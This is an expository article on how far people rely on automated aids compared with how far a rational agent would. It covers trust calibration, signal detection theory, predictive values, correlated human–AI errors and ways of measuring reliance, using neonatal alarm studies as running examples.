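# Descriptive and prescriptive trust: how far people rely on automation and how far a rational agent would

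## Trust, reliance and the two questions asked about them

An *aid* is an automated system that people work with, such as one that sounds alarms, suggests diagnoses, steers ships or produces finished pieces of work. Researchers can observe how far people act on an aid's output, and can often calculate how far they ought to, given how accurate the aid is and how bad each kind of mistake is. The two frequently differ. Research on the difference draws on human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), decision theory and, more recently, work on artificial intelligence.

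Researchers have measured both quantities in one hospital ward. The neonatal intensive care unit at Máxima Medical Centre in the Netherlands gives each infant a private room, so a nurse often learns of trouble only through a handheld device. It signals a critical alarm when, for example, an infant's blood oxygen saturation has stayed below 80% for ten seconds. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues pointed small cameras at the doors of ten infants' rooms for about 2,400 hours, during which nearly 6,000 critical alarms went off. A nurse was already in the room for roughly a third of them and came within 90 seconds for 26% of the rest. Yet most of the 56 nurses from the unit who filled in a questionnaire called critical alarms clinically relevant.

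Nurses report that when an alarm sounds, they look at the handheld at once, often check the waveform on another screen, and then decide whether to visit the infant. The odds of a visit were 1.47 times as high for a slow heart rate as for low oxygen, and 0.35 times as high for a ventilator alarm. Nurses visited more often when alarms lasted longer. They also visited infants with an acute illness such as sepsis more often than infants with chronic lung disease, whose alarms seldom require action.

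A rational agent in the nurse's place, with the same information and stakes, would respond to an alarm whenever the harm she could expect to prevent outweighed what would be lost by leaving her current task. Half of the low-oxygen alarms that sounded with no nurse present lasted ten seconds or less, while a nurse who did respond typically took 56 seconds to arrive, so many trips would have ended at the bed of an infant who had already recovered. The nurse usually has a second infant to look after as well. But earlier research links episodes of low oxygen longer than a minute, in infants born at or before 27 weeks, with later death and disability. The video cannot show whether a rational agent would respond to 26% of alarms, 10% or 60%, because Joshi and colleagues defined a clinically relevant alarm as one that brought a nurse into the room within 90 seconds, so the nurses' own behaviour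 determined which alarms counted as relevant.

Engineers and clinicians call an alarm *actionable* if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's decline, in the wording of the international standard cited in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. In a video study of 38 nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, 50 of 11,745 alarms met a similar test, or about one in 235, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, but HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that nurses reached the 50 urgent alarms in about a minute on average. Fifty is a small sample, though, and a reviewer who knows how an episode ended can judge an alarm more easily than a nurse who must decide at the time.

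### Names for the two questions

Decision theorists have names for these questions and for a third. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, call an analysis descriptive if it concerns how and why people think and act as they do, and normative if it concerns how an idealised, fully rational person would think and act. They call it prescriptive if it concerns how to help real people, who have limited attention and mixed feelings, to choose better. A descriptive model succeeds if it matches observed choices, a normative model if it acceptably idealises rational choice, and a prescriptive model if it helps people decide better.

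One of their examples illustrates the separation. Researchers asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Under treatment A, 10 people in 100 died during treatment, but 38 were alive after five years. Under treatment B, nobody died during treatment and 26 were alive after five years. When the researchers stated the figures as deaths, 61% of people chose B. When they stated the same figures as survivors, 37% did. Those percentages are the descriptive finding. Under the usual normative theory, the wording should not affect the choice, since both versions carry the same information. A prescriptive analyst has to address the effect, and one option is to show people both versions together, but most people who saw that they had contradicted themselves wanted to change one of their answers and were unsure which.

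Bell and colleagues note that some writers use "normative" and "prescriptive" interchangeably. Here, "prescriptive" means what they call normative, which is the choice a rational agent would make given stated information and stated costs. They use "prescriptive" for advice that helps real people do better, which is described here with plainer words such as advice, training or design. For example, Joshi and colleagues suggest that hospitals put waveform screens in the medication room and the corridors, which might be good advice even if nobody ever works out the ideal rate of response.

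Fischhoff (2010), in *Judgment and decision making*, adds that descriptive studies should examine behaviour in terms comparable to the normative analysis. For aids, this means measuring both actual and optimal behaviour as amounts of reliance. *Observed reliance* is how far people act on the aid, and *optimal reliance* is how far an agent who maximises expected payoff would act on it. Over-reliance is observed reliance above that optimum, and under-reliance is observed reliance below it. Fischhoff's normative analysis also starts from the decision maker's own values. This causes no problem in a laboratory, where the experimenter fixes the payoffs, but it is difficult to apply on a ward, where no one has specified how many interrupted feeds are as bad as one late response.

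### An attitude, a behaviour and a property of the machine

Much of the literature begins from trust instead of reliance, and for a long time its authors disagreed about what sort of thing trust was. Some defined it as an expectation, others as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, others as the state of being at risk that follows from acting. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, the review that many later researchers take as their starting point, sorted these out with a chain borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. They placed trust at the second link. It is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation where that person faces uncertainty and stands to lose something. Reliance sits at the far end of the chain, as behaviour. (Later work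 often asks people for a belief, such as how accurate they think the aid is, and calls the answer trust; the looser usage does little damage so long as nobody confuses either one with behaviour.)

*Trustworthiness* is a property of the machine. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) define it relative to a "contract", a particular thing a person counts on the system to do. An AI model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A monitor can be trustworthy for detecting a slow heart rate but much less so for detecting a real fall in oxygen.

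Each of the three can change without the others. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand, because there is no time to switch the controller on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so Lee and See warn against defining trust as behaviour. A researcher who does so will attribute effects of workload to trust. A person can also rely on something without trusting it. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) adopts a philosophical definition on which relying on something means acting on the supposition that it will do a certain thing, and a person can act on a supposition without believing it. A nurse on her first shift who goes to every alarm because the ward's rules require it relies on the monitor completely but may have no opinion of it.

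Trust can also differ from trustworthiness, sometimes with serious consequences. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of their potential benefit. Lee and See use both cases to motivate their review. Neither case includes a measurement of anyone's attitude, so trust is an explanation for the reliance that was observed.

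### How well trust fits the machine

Lee and See offer three measures of how well a person's trust fits an aid. One, *calibration*, is the correspondence between the person's trust and the aid's capabilities. They cite Bonnie Muir's 1987 work, an early statement of this idea for automation. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent what Lee and See call distrust, although other writers keep that word for an active belief that the aid will fail.

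*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a nurse works with two monitors, one whose alarms are true 20% of the time and one whose alarms are true 90% of the time, and she rates her trust in each at 55 points out of 100. Her average trust matches the monitors' average capability, but she trusts the bad monitor far too much and the good one far too little. A study that reports only how much people trust or follow an aid overall can miss large errors like these.

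*Specificity* has two forms. With high functional specificity, people trust particular functions of the aid instead of the aid as a whole. The Dutch nurses showed some functional specificity when they rated slow-heart alarms as the most reliable, ahead of low-oxygen and breathing alarms from the same equipment. With high temporal specificity, people's trust changes as the aid's capability changes from moment to moment. Handling an infant tends to set off alarms, so a nurse with temporally specific trust would discount an alarm that sounds while a colleague is changing a nappy but take the same alarm seriously ten minutes later.

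These measures are clear as ideas but harder to apply than the diagonal on the graph suggests. Trust and capability need a common scale before anyone can say that one exceeds the other, and a rating of five out of seven does not convert into a percentage of true alarms. Even perfectly calibrated trust does not determine how a person should act, because optimal reliance depends on the harm each kind of error would do as well as on the automation's accuracy. A nurse may believe, correctly, that only one cardiac-arrest alarm in twenty is real. Her trust in each alarm is low, but she should still rely on the alarms completely and run to all twenty, because missing an arrest does far more harm than running to a false alarm.

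The older pair of terms, misuse and disuse, concerns behaviour directly. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use *misuse* for over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly or to make biased decisions, and *disuse* for neglecting or underusing it. They add *abuse* for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how the people left working with it will perform. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

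They write that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that false alarms are often plentiful because whoever set the alarm's threshold ignored the base rate (how common the condition is). If the condition is rare enough, most alarms will be false even with a good detector. An operator who then learns to ignore the alarm counts as a case of disuse, though she may be doing exactly what a rational agent would do. Calling behavior "disuse" or "misuse" means judging that reliance is too low or too high, and that judgment requires a calculation of optimal reliance. Without that calculation, a low response rate is evidence only that reliance is low.

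### Warranted trust

A person's trust can match a machine's trustworthiness by luck. A doctor might think highly of a diagnostic program because it has a handsome interface, and the program might happen to be good, since companies with money to spend on the interface often have money to spend on the model. Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's real capability would change the trust. The doctor's trust is unwarranted because she would go on trusting the program if it got worse but kept the same interface. Jacovi and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

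The definition suggests measuring people's trust, making the system actually better or worse, for instance by replacing it with an oracle or damaging its predictions, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues also insist that the person must have something at stake, because trust requires risk. Asking volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness.

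Jacovi and colleagues treat warranted trust as roughly what others call calibrated trust, though the two differ slightly. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) observes that warranted trust will mostly be appropriate but that appropriate trust need not be warranted. The doctor with the handsome interface is an example of appropriate trust that is not warranted. Warranted trust can also be inappropriate. A person whose trust rises and falls with a system's accuracy, but is always thirty points too high, passes the causal test and still overtrusts. The test detects whether trust responds to capability, so it is closer to a test of resolution than of calibration.

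### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting machines. Their argument starts with trust between people. Annette Baier held in 1986 that trusting someone means relying on their good will, which explains why people feel betrayed when a promise is broken but only disappointed when a stool breaks. Others replace good will with a commitment or a moral obligation, but the common formula is that trust is reliance plus some extra factor. Because AI systems have no good will and take on no obligations, Mark Ryan and Joshua Hatherley both concluded in 2020 that people can rely on them but cannot trust them. On this view, "trust in AI" is at best a loose name for well-grounded reliance.

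Ferrario replies that every extra factor proposed to distinguish trust from reliance has met counterexamples, even among people. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim, so relying on good will is not enough for trust. An account that is unsettled for humans is a weak basis for ruling out trust in machines. Pope (2024), in *The Conditions of Trust*, argues that trust comes in many forms, which share the function of disposing people to rely on something. On this view, trust in AI is plainly possible, and the question is whether people should have it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people attribute intentions to AI models, whether or not the models have any, so the word "reliance" leaves out part of what goes on in the user's mind.

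That last reply does not really answer the objection, because Ryan and Hatherley make a claim about what machines are, while Jacovi and colleagues make one about how users regard them. The claims could both be true, in which case people have an attitude towards AI that is not properly applicable to it. This dispute matters little for comparing what people do with what a rational agent would do, since both sides accept that people rely on machines and can do so too much or too little.

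Ferrario's own proposal matters more in practice. He treats trust as a property of reliance. Other things equal, the less a person monitors what they rely on, the more they trust it. He imagines a lung specialist, Bob, who accepts an AI system's reading of an X-ray when it is correct and rejects it when it is wrong. His colleagues do equally well. But before he decides, Bob also studies the system's documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. A count of accepted and rejected readings would show no difference between Bob and the others, so a researcher would have to record how often each of them checks and the time and other resources this takes.

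## How much a rational agent would rely on an aid

Bob's checks take time, and deciding whether they are worth it requires a separate calculation. A simpler case is a person who hears an alarm and must immediately decide whether to act or carry on, based only on the alarm. If she acts when there is no signal (the condition the alarm is meant to detect), she bears a cost C_FA, such as an interrupted feed. If she carries on when there is a signal, she bears a cost C_miss. Both are in addition to what the right action would have cost in the same situation.

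Write p for the probability that the alarm is true. Acting costs her (1 − p) × C_FA on average, and carrying on costs her p × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper whenever

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold probability for acting is one half. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If only one in twenty cardiac-arrest alarms is real, a nurse who runs to every alarm acts rationally as long as a missed arrest is more than 19 times as bad as a wasted run.

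By the same algebra, a wrong choice increases the expected loss by (C_FA + C_miss) multiplied by the distance between p and the threshold. The increase is small for a borderline alarm, but it can be large when the agent ignores an alarm that is almost certainly true or responds to one that is almost certainly false.

### Predictive values

The probability p differs from the aid's accuracy because it depends on how common signals are and on whether the aid sounds an alarm. Suppose that 5% of cases contain a signal, and that an aid detects 90% of signals and gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases without one. In 1,000 cases, the aid sounds for 45 of the 50 with a signal and for 95 of the 950 without one. Of its 140 alarms, 45 are true, so its *positive predictive value* is 32%. Of the 860 cases in which it stays silent, 855 contain no signal, so its *negative predictive value* is 99.4%.

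If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, an agent who has only the alarm as evidence never acts on it, because the chance of a signal after an alarm is 32%, which is below one half. Never acting is right 95% of the time, while following the aid is right 90% of the time. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the agent acts on every alarm, because 32% is above the 9% threshold for acting. She still carries on when the aid is silent, since the chance of a signal is then only 0.6%. She starts to act on alarms when a miss is 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm (95 divided by 45). Once a miss is more than 171 times as bad (855 divided by 5), she should act even when the aid is silent, so the aid again makes no difference to what she does.

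An agent with no evidence of her own therefore treats all alarms from the same aid alike, as long as the consequences of each kind of error stay the same. She should not act on 32% of them just because 32% are true. Doing so would lead to about 61 errors on the 140 alarms, compared with 45 if she ignored them all, when ignoring a true alarm is as bad as acting on a false one. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) includes a version of this habit, called probability matching, among its models of how people might use aids.

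The same holds for aids that give advice. In an analysis from the late 1980s, *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) imagine a user who gets 60% of problems right and an aid that gets 70% right. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but cannot tell good advice from bad. When she rejects advice, she has less time left to solve the problem herself, and her accuracy falls to 40%. Overall she is right 55% of the time, less than the 60% she would get without the aid or the 70% she would get by always following it.

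### Coleman's condition

The sociologist James Coleman gave a matching condition for trust between people in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). A rational person places trust when the odds that the other party will honour it exceed the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain:

p / (1 − p) > L / G.

For an alarm, the loss L in Coleman's condition is C_FA, the cost of acting on a false alarm, and the gain G is C_miss, the cost avoided by acting on a true one. Substituting these and rearranging gives the threshold above. It is easy to use the wrong p, which must be the probability that this particular message is true. Someone who used the aid's 90% accuracy instead would get odds of nine to one and act on every alarm even if the two costs were equal, although the real odds are 45 to 95. For silence, the loss and gain are swapped, because relying on it avoids a needless action but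 risks a miss.

The condition also shows when miscalibrated trust does harm. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) counts trust as appropriate only if the believed probability of success equals the real one. By this definition, a nurse who believes that 60% of the alarms in the example are true overtrusts them. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, her mistake does no harm, because she would act on every alarm even with the right belief. If the two errors are equally bad, she acts on all 140 alarms and makes 95 errors, whereas with the right belief she would ignore them all and make 45.

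### Compliance and reliance on silence

Meyer's 2004 paper *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* separated two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds. *Reliance on silence*, which Meyer called simply "reliance", is refraining from action when the alarm is silent. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, restates Meyer's analysis. Of the two predictive values, compliance should depend only on the positive one and reliance on silence only on the negative one.

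A person who has just heard a warning already knows which message she received, so how often the aid's all-cl

messages are correct has no bearing on whether this warning is true. Wiczorek and colleagues built pairs of aids that illustrate this. In one pair, 90% of the warnings from each aid were correct, but the all-clear messages were correct 75% of the time for one aid and 95% of the time for the other. The second aid is a much better detector, but a rational user would respond to warnings from both in the same way and would treat only their all-clear messages differently.

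A single rating of trust in an aid cannot guide both how much a person should comply with its alerts and how much they should rely on its silence. An aid can deserve strong compliance and weak reliance, or the reverse, and changing its settings often raises one while lowering the other.

### The person's own evidence

People who hear an alarm usually have other evidence too. A nurse can glance at the waveform, and a doctor has examined the patient. *Signal detection theory*, which dates from the 1940s, describes how to use such evidence. It treats what a person perceives in each case as a number. The number tends to be higher when there is a signal, but it varies, so some cases without a signal have higher numbers than some cases with one. In the standard version, the numbers follow two bell curves of equal width, one for cases with a signal and one for cases without.

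Two quantities then describe the person. Her *sensitivity*, d', is the distance between the peaks of the curves, measured in standard deviations, and is zero if she is guessing. Her *response criterion* is the number above which she answers "signal". If she lowers it, she catches more signals and raises more false alarms, but her d' stays the same. An observer can calculate d' from her answers as d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The aid in the example, with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, has a d' of 2.56.

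If the designer raises the same detector's threshold until its false-alarm rate falls to 1%, its hit rate drops to about 59%. Its positive predictive value rises from 32% to 76%, and its negative predictive value falls from 99.4% to 97.9%. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a rational agent would ignore the original alarm but act on the stricter one. If a miss is ten times as bad, she would act on the alarm under either setting, but she would be better off with the original one, because the stricter aid misses 20 signals in 1,000 cases instead of five.

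The best criterion depends on the base rate and the costs. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, write it as a likelihood ratio, β, which is how many times likelier the evidence must be under "signal" than under "no signal" before the person should answer "signal":

β = [(1 − P) / P] × (C_FA / C_miss),

where P is the probability of a signal before she looks. This is the threshold rule for p again, rewritten so that it applies to the evidence. The matching point on her evidence scale, counted from midway between the two peaks, is c = ln β / d'.

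### A separate criterion for each message

Robinson and Sorkin's *contingent criterion model* (1985) extends this to a person with an aid. The aid gives its message first, and the person then judges her own evidence, using a lenient criterion after an alarm and a strict one after silence. Her best criterion after each message comes from the same formula, with P replaced by the probability of a signal given that message. This probability is the positive predictive value after an alarm and one minus the negative predictive value after silence.

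In the running example, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a person without the aid should answer "signal" when her evidence favours a signal by at least 19 to 1. With the aid, she needs only 2.1 to 1 after an alarm, but 171 to 1 when there is no alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, all three ratios are divided by ten, so after an alarm she should answer "signal" even when her own evidence is somewhat against it.

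*Leaving money on the table* has an online supplement that gives the team's resulting performance. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* splits the team's hit rate into signals the aid caught and signals it missed:

team hit rate = HR_aid × Φ(d'/2 − c_alarm) + (1 − HR_aid) × Φ(d'/2 − c_silence).

Here d' is the person's sensitivity without the aid, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The formula for the team's false alarm rate is the same, except that the aid's false alarm rate replaces its hit rate and −d'/2 replaces d'/2. For a person with a d' of 2 whose errors are unrelated to the aid's, the formulas give the following expected costs per 1,000 cases, where one false alarm costs 1.

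| Policy | Equal costs | Miss ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 50 | 500 |
| Always act | 950 | 950 |
| Do whatever the aid indicates | 100 | 145 |
| Person alone, best criterion | 40 | 213 |
| Person with aid, best criterion after each message | 25 | 96 |

The aid is useful in both columns. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, distinguish a signal's standalone value from its *marginal value*, which is what it adds to information the person already has. In the equal-cost column, the aid's standalone value is zero, because a person with only the aid can do no better than never acting. Its marginal value is considerable, because it cuts the person's errors from 40 to 25. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can be any number from zero upwards. One of their examples is a disease so rare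 that neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's could justify treatment alone, although the two together could.

A rational person who has evidence besides the alarm also acts on some alarms and ignores others. If a miss is as bad as a needless response, she acts on 29% of the alarms in the example, while someone with no other evidence would act on none. If a miss is ten times as bad, she acts on 59%, while the other person would act on all of them. So to judge the Dutch nurses' 26%, we would also need to know how much they could see for themselves.

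Meyer and Kuchar point out that the gap between the two best criteria, measured as a difference in ln β, depends only on the aid, not on the costs or the person's own sensitivity. In both columns of the example's table, the person needs evidence 81 times as strong after silence as after an alarm. The gap should be zero for a useless aid and infinite for a perfect one.

Meyer and Kuchar turn this into a measure by dividing the gap a person actually leaves between her criteria by the optimal gap. They call the result her degree of trust, although by Lee and See's definitions it is a measure of reliance. At 1 she weights the aid correctly. Near 0 the team performs like the person alone, and at very high values it performs like the aid alone. The two kinds of error have unequal consequences. Giving too little weight to an aid half as sensitive as oneself wastes almost nothing, because there was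 little to gain, while giving it too much can drag the team below what the person would have achieved without it. If the aid is three times as sensitive as the person, the greater danger is underweighting it, which leaves the team worse than the aid working alone. (People tend to move their criteria too little for good aids, and *Leaving money on the table* (2025) attributes the usual shortfall in performance to disuse.)

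### Pooling evidence instead of verdicts

An alarm that only sounds or stays silent throws away information, since a reading just over its threshold produces the same sound as an extreme one. Suppose instead that the aid reports how strong its evidence is. The person can then take a weighted sum of the two readings. If her weights are a and b, the peaks for "signal" and "no signal" in the combined score lie a × d'_person + b × d'_aid apart. When the two sets of errors are independent, the spread of the score is √(a² + b²). Dividing the distance by the spread gives the team's sensitivity, which is greatest when each weight is proportional to the sensitivity of its source. The result is

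d'_team = √(d'_person² + d'_aid²).

If a person has a d' of 2 and an aid has a d' of 3, *optimal weighting* gives the pair a d' of √13, or 3.61, compared with 3 for the aid alone. If signals make up half of all cases, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the aid alone makes errors in 6.7% of cases and the pair in 3.6%.

*Uniform weighting*, which counts both readings equally, gives a sensitivity of (2 + 3) / √2, or 3.54. It beats the stronger source alone as long as the weaker source has more than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity. A person who knows only that she and the aid are roughly comparable can average the two readings and lose very little compared with using the exact weights.

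Team sensitivity falls further when the aid reports only yes or no. Meyer and Kuchar computed the best possible team sensitivity for many pairs of person and yes/no aid, with the aid's threshold also set optimally, and found that √(d'_person² + d'_aid² − 0.3 × d'_person × d'_aid) fits the results closely. For a person with a d' of 2 and an aid with a d' of 3, it gives 3.35, so the gain over the aid alone is a little over half of what pooled evidence would allow. The gain over the better detector shrinks quickly as the difference in d' grows: two detectors with a d' of 1 can reach about 1.3 together, while an aid with a d' of 2 and a person with a d' of 1 can reach only 2.06.

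Meyer and Kuchar conclude that combining a person and an aid often adds little, and that designers should sometimes use only one of them. The same argument implies that a person may add little to an aid. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to measure how much of an outcome the human in a system determines, and find that the share is often low even when the human formally has a major role. When the aid is far more sensitive than the person, a rational person mostly follows its recommendations, so requiring a human to make the final decision may change few decisions.

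A person who can add something to the aid's advice must still judge when to follow it. Lehner and colleagues' user, who did worse with the aid than without it, improves from 55% to 66% accuracy if she accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad. That is still below the 70% she would get by always following the aid. A user who accepts 90% of the good advice and 10% of the bad reaches 68% even with an aid that is right only 55% of the time, which is better than both the aid alone and her own unaided 60%.

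### Errors in common

The formulas so far assume that, among cases of the same kind, the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's, but they are often related. A blurred X-ray misleads both the radiologist and the program, and an AI system trained on doctors' diagnoses may have learned the doctors' mistakes.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, derive how the accuracy of a human–machine pair depends on the correlation ρ between their errors. In the notation used here, their result makes the sensitivity of the best possible combination

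d'_team = √[(d'_person² + d'_aid² − 2ρ × d'_person × d'_aid) / (1 − ρ²)].

The middle column below shows the best possible team performance for a person with a d' of 2 and an aid with a d' of 3. The right-hand column shows the team's performance if the person keeps the weights 2 and 3, which would be right only if the person's errors and the aid's were independent.

| Correlation of errors | Best weights | Weights for independent errors |
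|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.60 | 4.54 |
| 0 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| 0.2 | 3.32 | 3.31 |
| 0.4 | 3.12 | 3.08 |
| 0.67 | 3.00 | 2.84 |
| 0.9 | 3.40 | 2.66 |

A correlation of 0.4 between the noise in the person's reading and the noise in the aid's removes about four fifths of the gain over the aid alone. The gain disappears when the correlation reaches two thirds, the ratio of the weaker sensitivity to the stronger, and a rational person would then ignore her own evidence and follow the aid. Above two thirds, the best achievable performance rises again because the two readings share so much noise that her own serves mainly to show how large the noise is in that case. The best rule then subtracts part of her reading from the aid's. To use it, she would have to know the correlation accurately and count her own impression of a signal as evidence against one. Few people would do this, so strong correlation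 is a disadvantage in practice.

Once the correlation passes about 0.48, the right-hand column falls below 3, which means that a person who weights both sources as if they were independent does worse than the aid alone. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. Amin and colleagues model it with a human and an AI system who draw on a common pool of evidence, so that the human counts some facts twice. More information can never hurt a rational agent, who is free to ignore it, but they show that it can hurt a person who neglects the overlap. With little overlap, the AI still improves her decisions. With moderate overlap, a strong AI improves them but a weak one makes them worse. With heavy overlap, either the human alone or the AI alone makes better decisions than the human with the AI.

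Lehner and colleagues' user shows the same effect with simple right and wrong answers. Suppose she accepts 70% of good advice and 30% of bad, and keeps her 60% accuracy whenever she works alone. If her errors are independent of the aid's, she is right 74% of the time, which beats the aid's 70%. If the aid can solve every problem she can, she is right 67% of the time and would do better to accept all its advice.

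Real correlations vary by task. Steyvers and colleagues had people and image-recognition networks classify 4,800 pictures. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person therefore had more to gain by consulting a network than by consulting another person of similar skill. The networks were typical of 2022 or earlier, and the 0.4 figure may not apply to language models, which learn from what people write.

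### When one of the numbers is missing

Calculating how much a rational agent would rely on an aid requires the base rate, the harm from a miss and from a false alarm, the hit and false alarm rates of both the aid and the person, and the correlation between their errors. Outside a laboratory, at least one of these is usually a guess, and the answer is more sensitive to some guesses than to others.

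Whether a rational agent would act on an aid's alarms also depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of cases that contain a signal. An aid with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate has a positive predictive value of 8% if one case in a hundred contains a signal, and of 69% if one in five does. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, an agent with no other evidence should act on the aid's alarms once the base rate passes 10%. If a miss is ten times as bad, that threshold falls to 1.1%. An aid that moves from a specialist clinic to general screening, where the disease is much rarer, may therefore deserve far less compliance even though the aid itself hasn't changed.

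Not knowing the exact costs matters less if they are known to lie within a range. The agent in the example should act on alarms and trust the silences as long as a miss is between 2.1 and 171 times as bad as a false alarm, so she needs to know only that it falls within those limits. Halpern, Albert and colleagues apply the same idea to diagnostic tests in *Comparison of Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*. A receiver operating characteristic curve plots a detector's hit rate against its false alarm rate as its criterion moves, and the best point on the curve is where its slope equals β. Halpern and colleagues compare tests at the best points for slopes from 0.1 to 3.0, which shows whether one test is better throughout that range or only under certain costs and base rates. In the running example, the slope is 1.9 when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm but 19 when the two are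 equally bad, so a range chosen for one setting may not cover another.

An agent who is unsure of the aid's error rates can average over the possible rates. If she thinks the false alarm rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, she should treat a single alarm as if the rate were 10%. The uncertainty matters more over many alarms, because she can use each outcome she sees to revise her estimate of the rate.

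The hardest case is an AI system whose accuracy on the task nobody has measured. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who forecasts a quantity, such as the result of an experiment, and can also ask an AI for its forecast. She can cheaply collect many AI forecasts and compare them with her own, but finding out the truth is expensive, so she does not know how closely the AI's forecasts track it. She wants a rule for using the AI that is guaranteed to do no worse than her own forecast, provided the AI's accuracy falls within the limits she is prepared to assume.

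If she knew all the correlations, any new information in the AI's forecast would be enough to help her. Without that knowledge she needs more. Byun and Wilder prove that a safe rule exists if the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum positive covariance δ with the truth and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers. She takes the part of the AI's forecast that her own does not predict, and adds a cautious fraction of it to her own. If the errors may be positively correlated, the largest covariance between them that she thinks possible, γ, must satisfy

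γ < δ × (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of the variation in the truth that her own forecasts explain. A forecaster who explains 20% of it can tolerate shared error of up to 80% of δ. One who explains 64% can tolerate only 36%. The better she already is, the less room there is for an AI of unknown quality to help her safely, and Byun and Wilder read reliance under those conditions as a step towards letting the AI replace her. In the forecasting and social-science data they examined, people's errors and language models' errors were positively correlated. Prompts that asked the model to look for factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

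Requiring a guarantee against every possibility is stricter than maximising expected payoff. An agent who is willing to put probabilities on how good the AI might be can use its forecast whenever, averaged over those possibilities, it would improve her own. Two people with the same information and stakes can then differ in how far they should rely on an untested system, because they start from different beliefs about it.

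## Measuring how much people trust and rely

To compare people with a rational agent, researchers need one number for what people do and another for what the agent would do. They get the first by counting people's choices or asking about their trust. Different ways of counting can produce very different scores from the same choices.

Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of an aid. On her own she would get 70 right. The aid gets 80 right, and their errors are unrelated. Both are then right on 56 questions and both wrong on 6. Only the aid is right on 24 and only she is right on 14, so they disagree on 38. She cannot tell good advice from bad, and when they disagree she switches to the aid's answer half the time, at random.

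### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure of reliance is the *agreement rate*:

agreement rate = final answers that match the aid's / all answers.

Her final answers match the aid's on 81% of the 100 questions. On 62 questions, her first answer was already the same as the aid's, so these would have matched without any advice. The other 19 matches come from the 38 questions where her first answer differed. The table compares her with a man who knows the subject better and ignores the aid.

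| | She gives way half the time | He ignores the aid |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already matched the aid's | 62 | 84 |
| Disagreed, then switched to the aid's answer | 19 | 0 |
| Disagreed, then kept own answer | 19 | 16 |
| Agreement rate | 81% | 84% |
| Switch rate | 50% | 0% |

If reliance is measured by agreement, the man who ignores the aid appears to rely on it more than the woman who often follows it. Agreement also rises when an aid becomes more accurate, even if nobody's behaviour changes. For example, a person who answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and never looks at the aid will agree with it on 68% of them if the aid is right 80% of the time, and on 74% if the aid is right 90% of the time.

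The last row of the table avoids this problem by leaving out the questions on which person and aid agreed from the start:

switch rate = answers changed to match the aid's / first answers that differed from the aid's.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its main measures to cases where the person's first answer differs from the aid's, since only these clearly show reliance. The switch rate, the share of these cases in which the person adopts the aid's answer, is the *reliance level* needed for a comparison with a rational agent. If a is the share of first answers that match the aid's and s is the switch rate, the final agreement rate is a + (1 − a) × s, provided that nobody abandons an answer the aid has confirmed.

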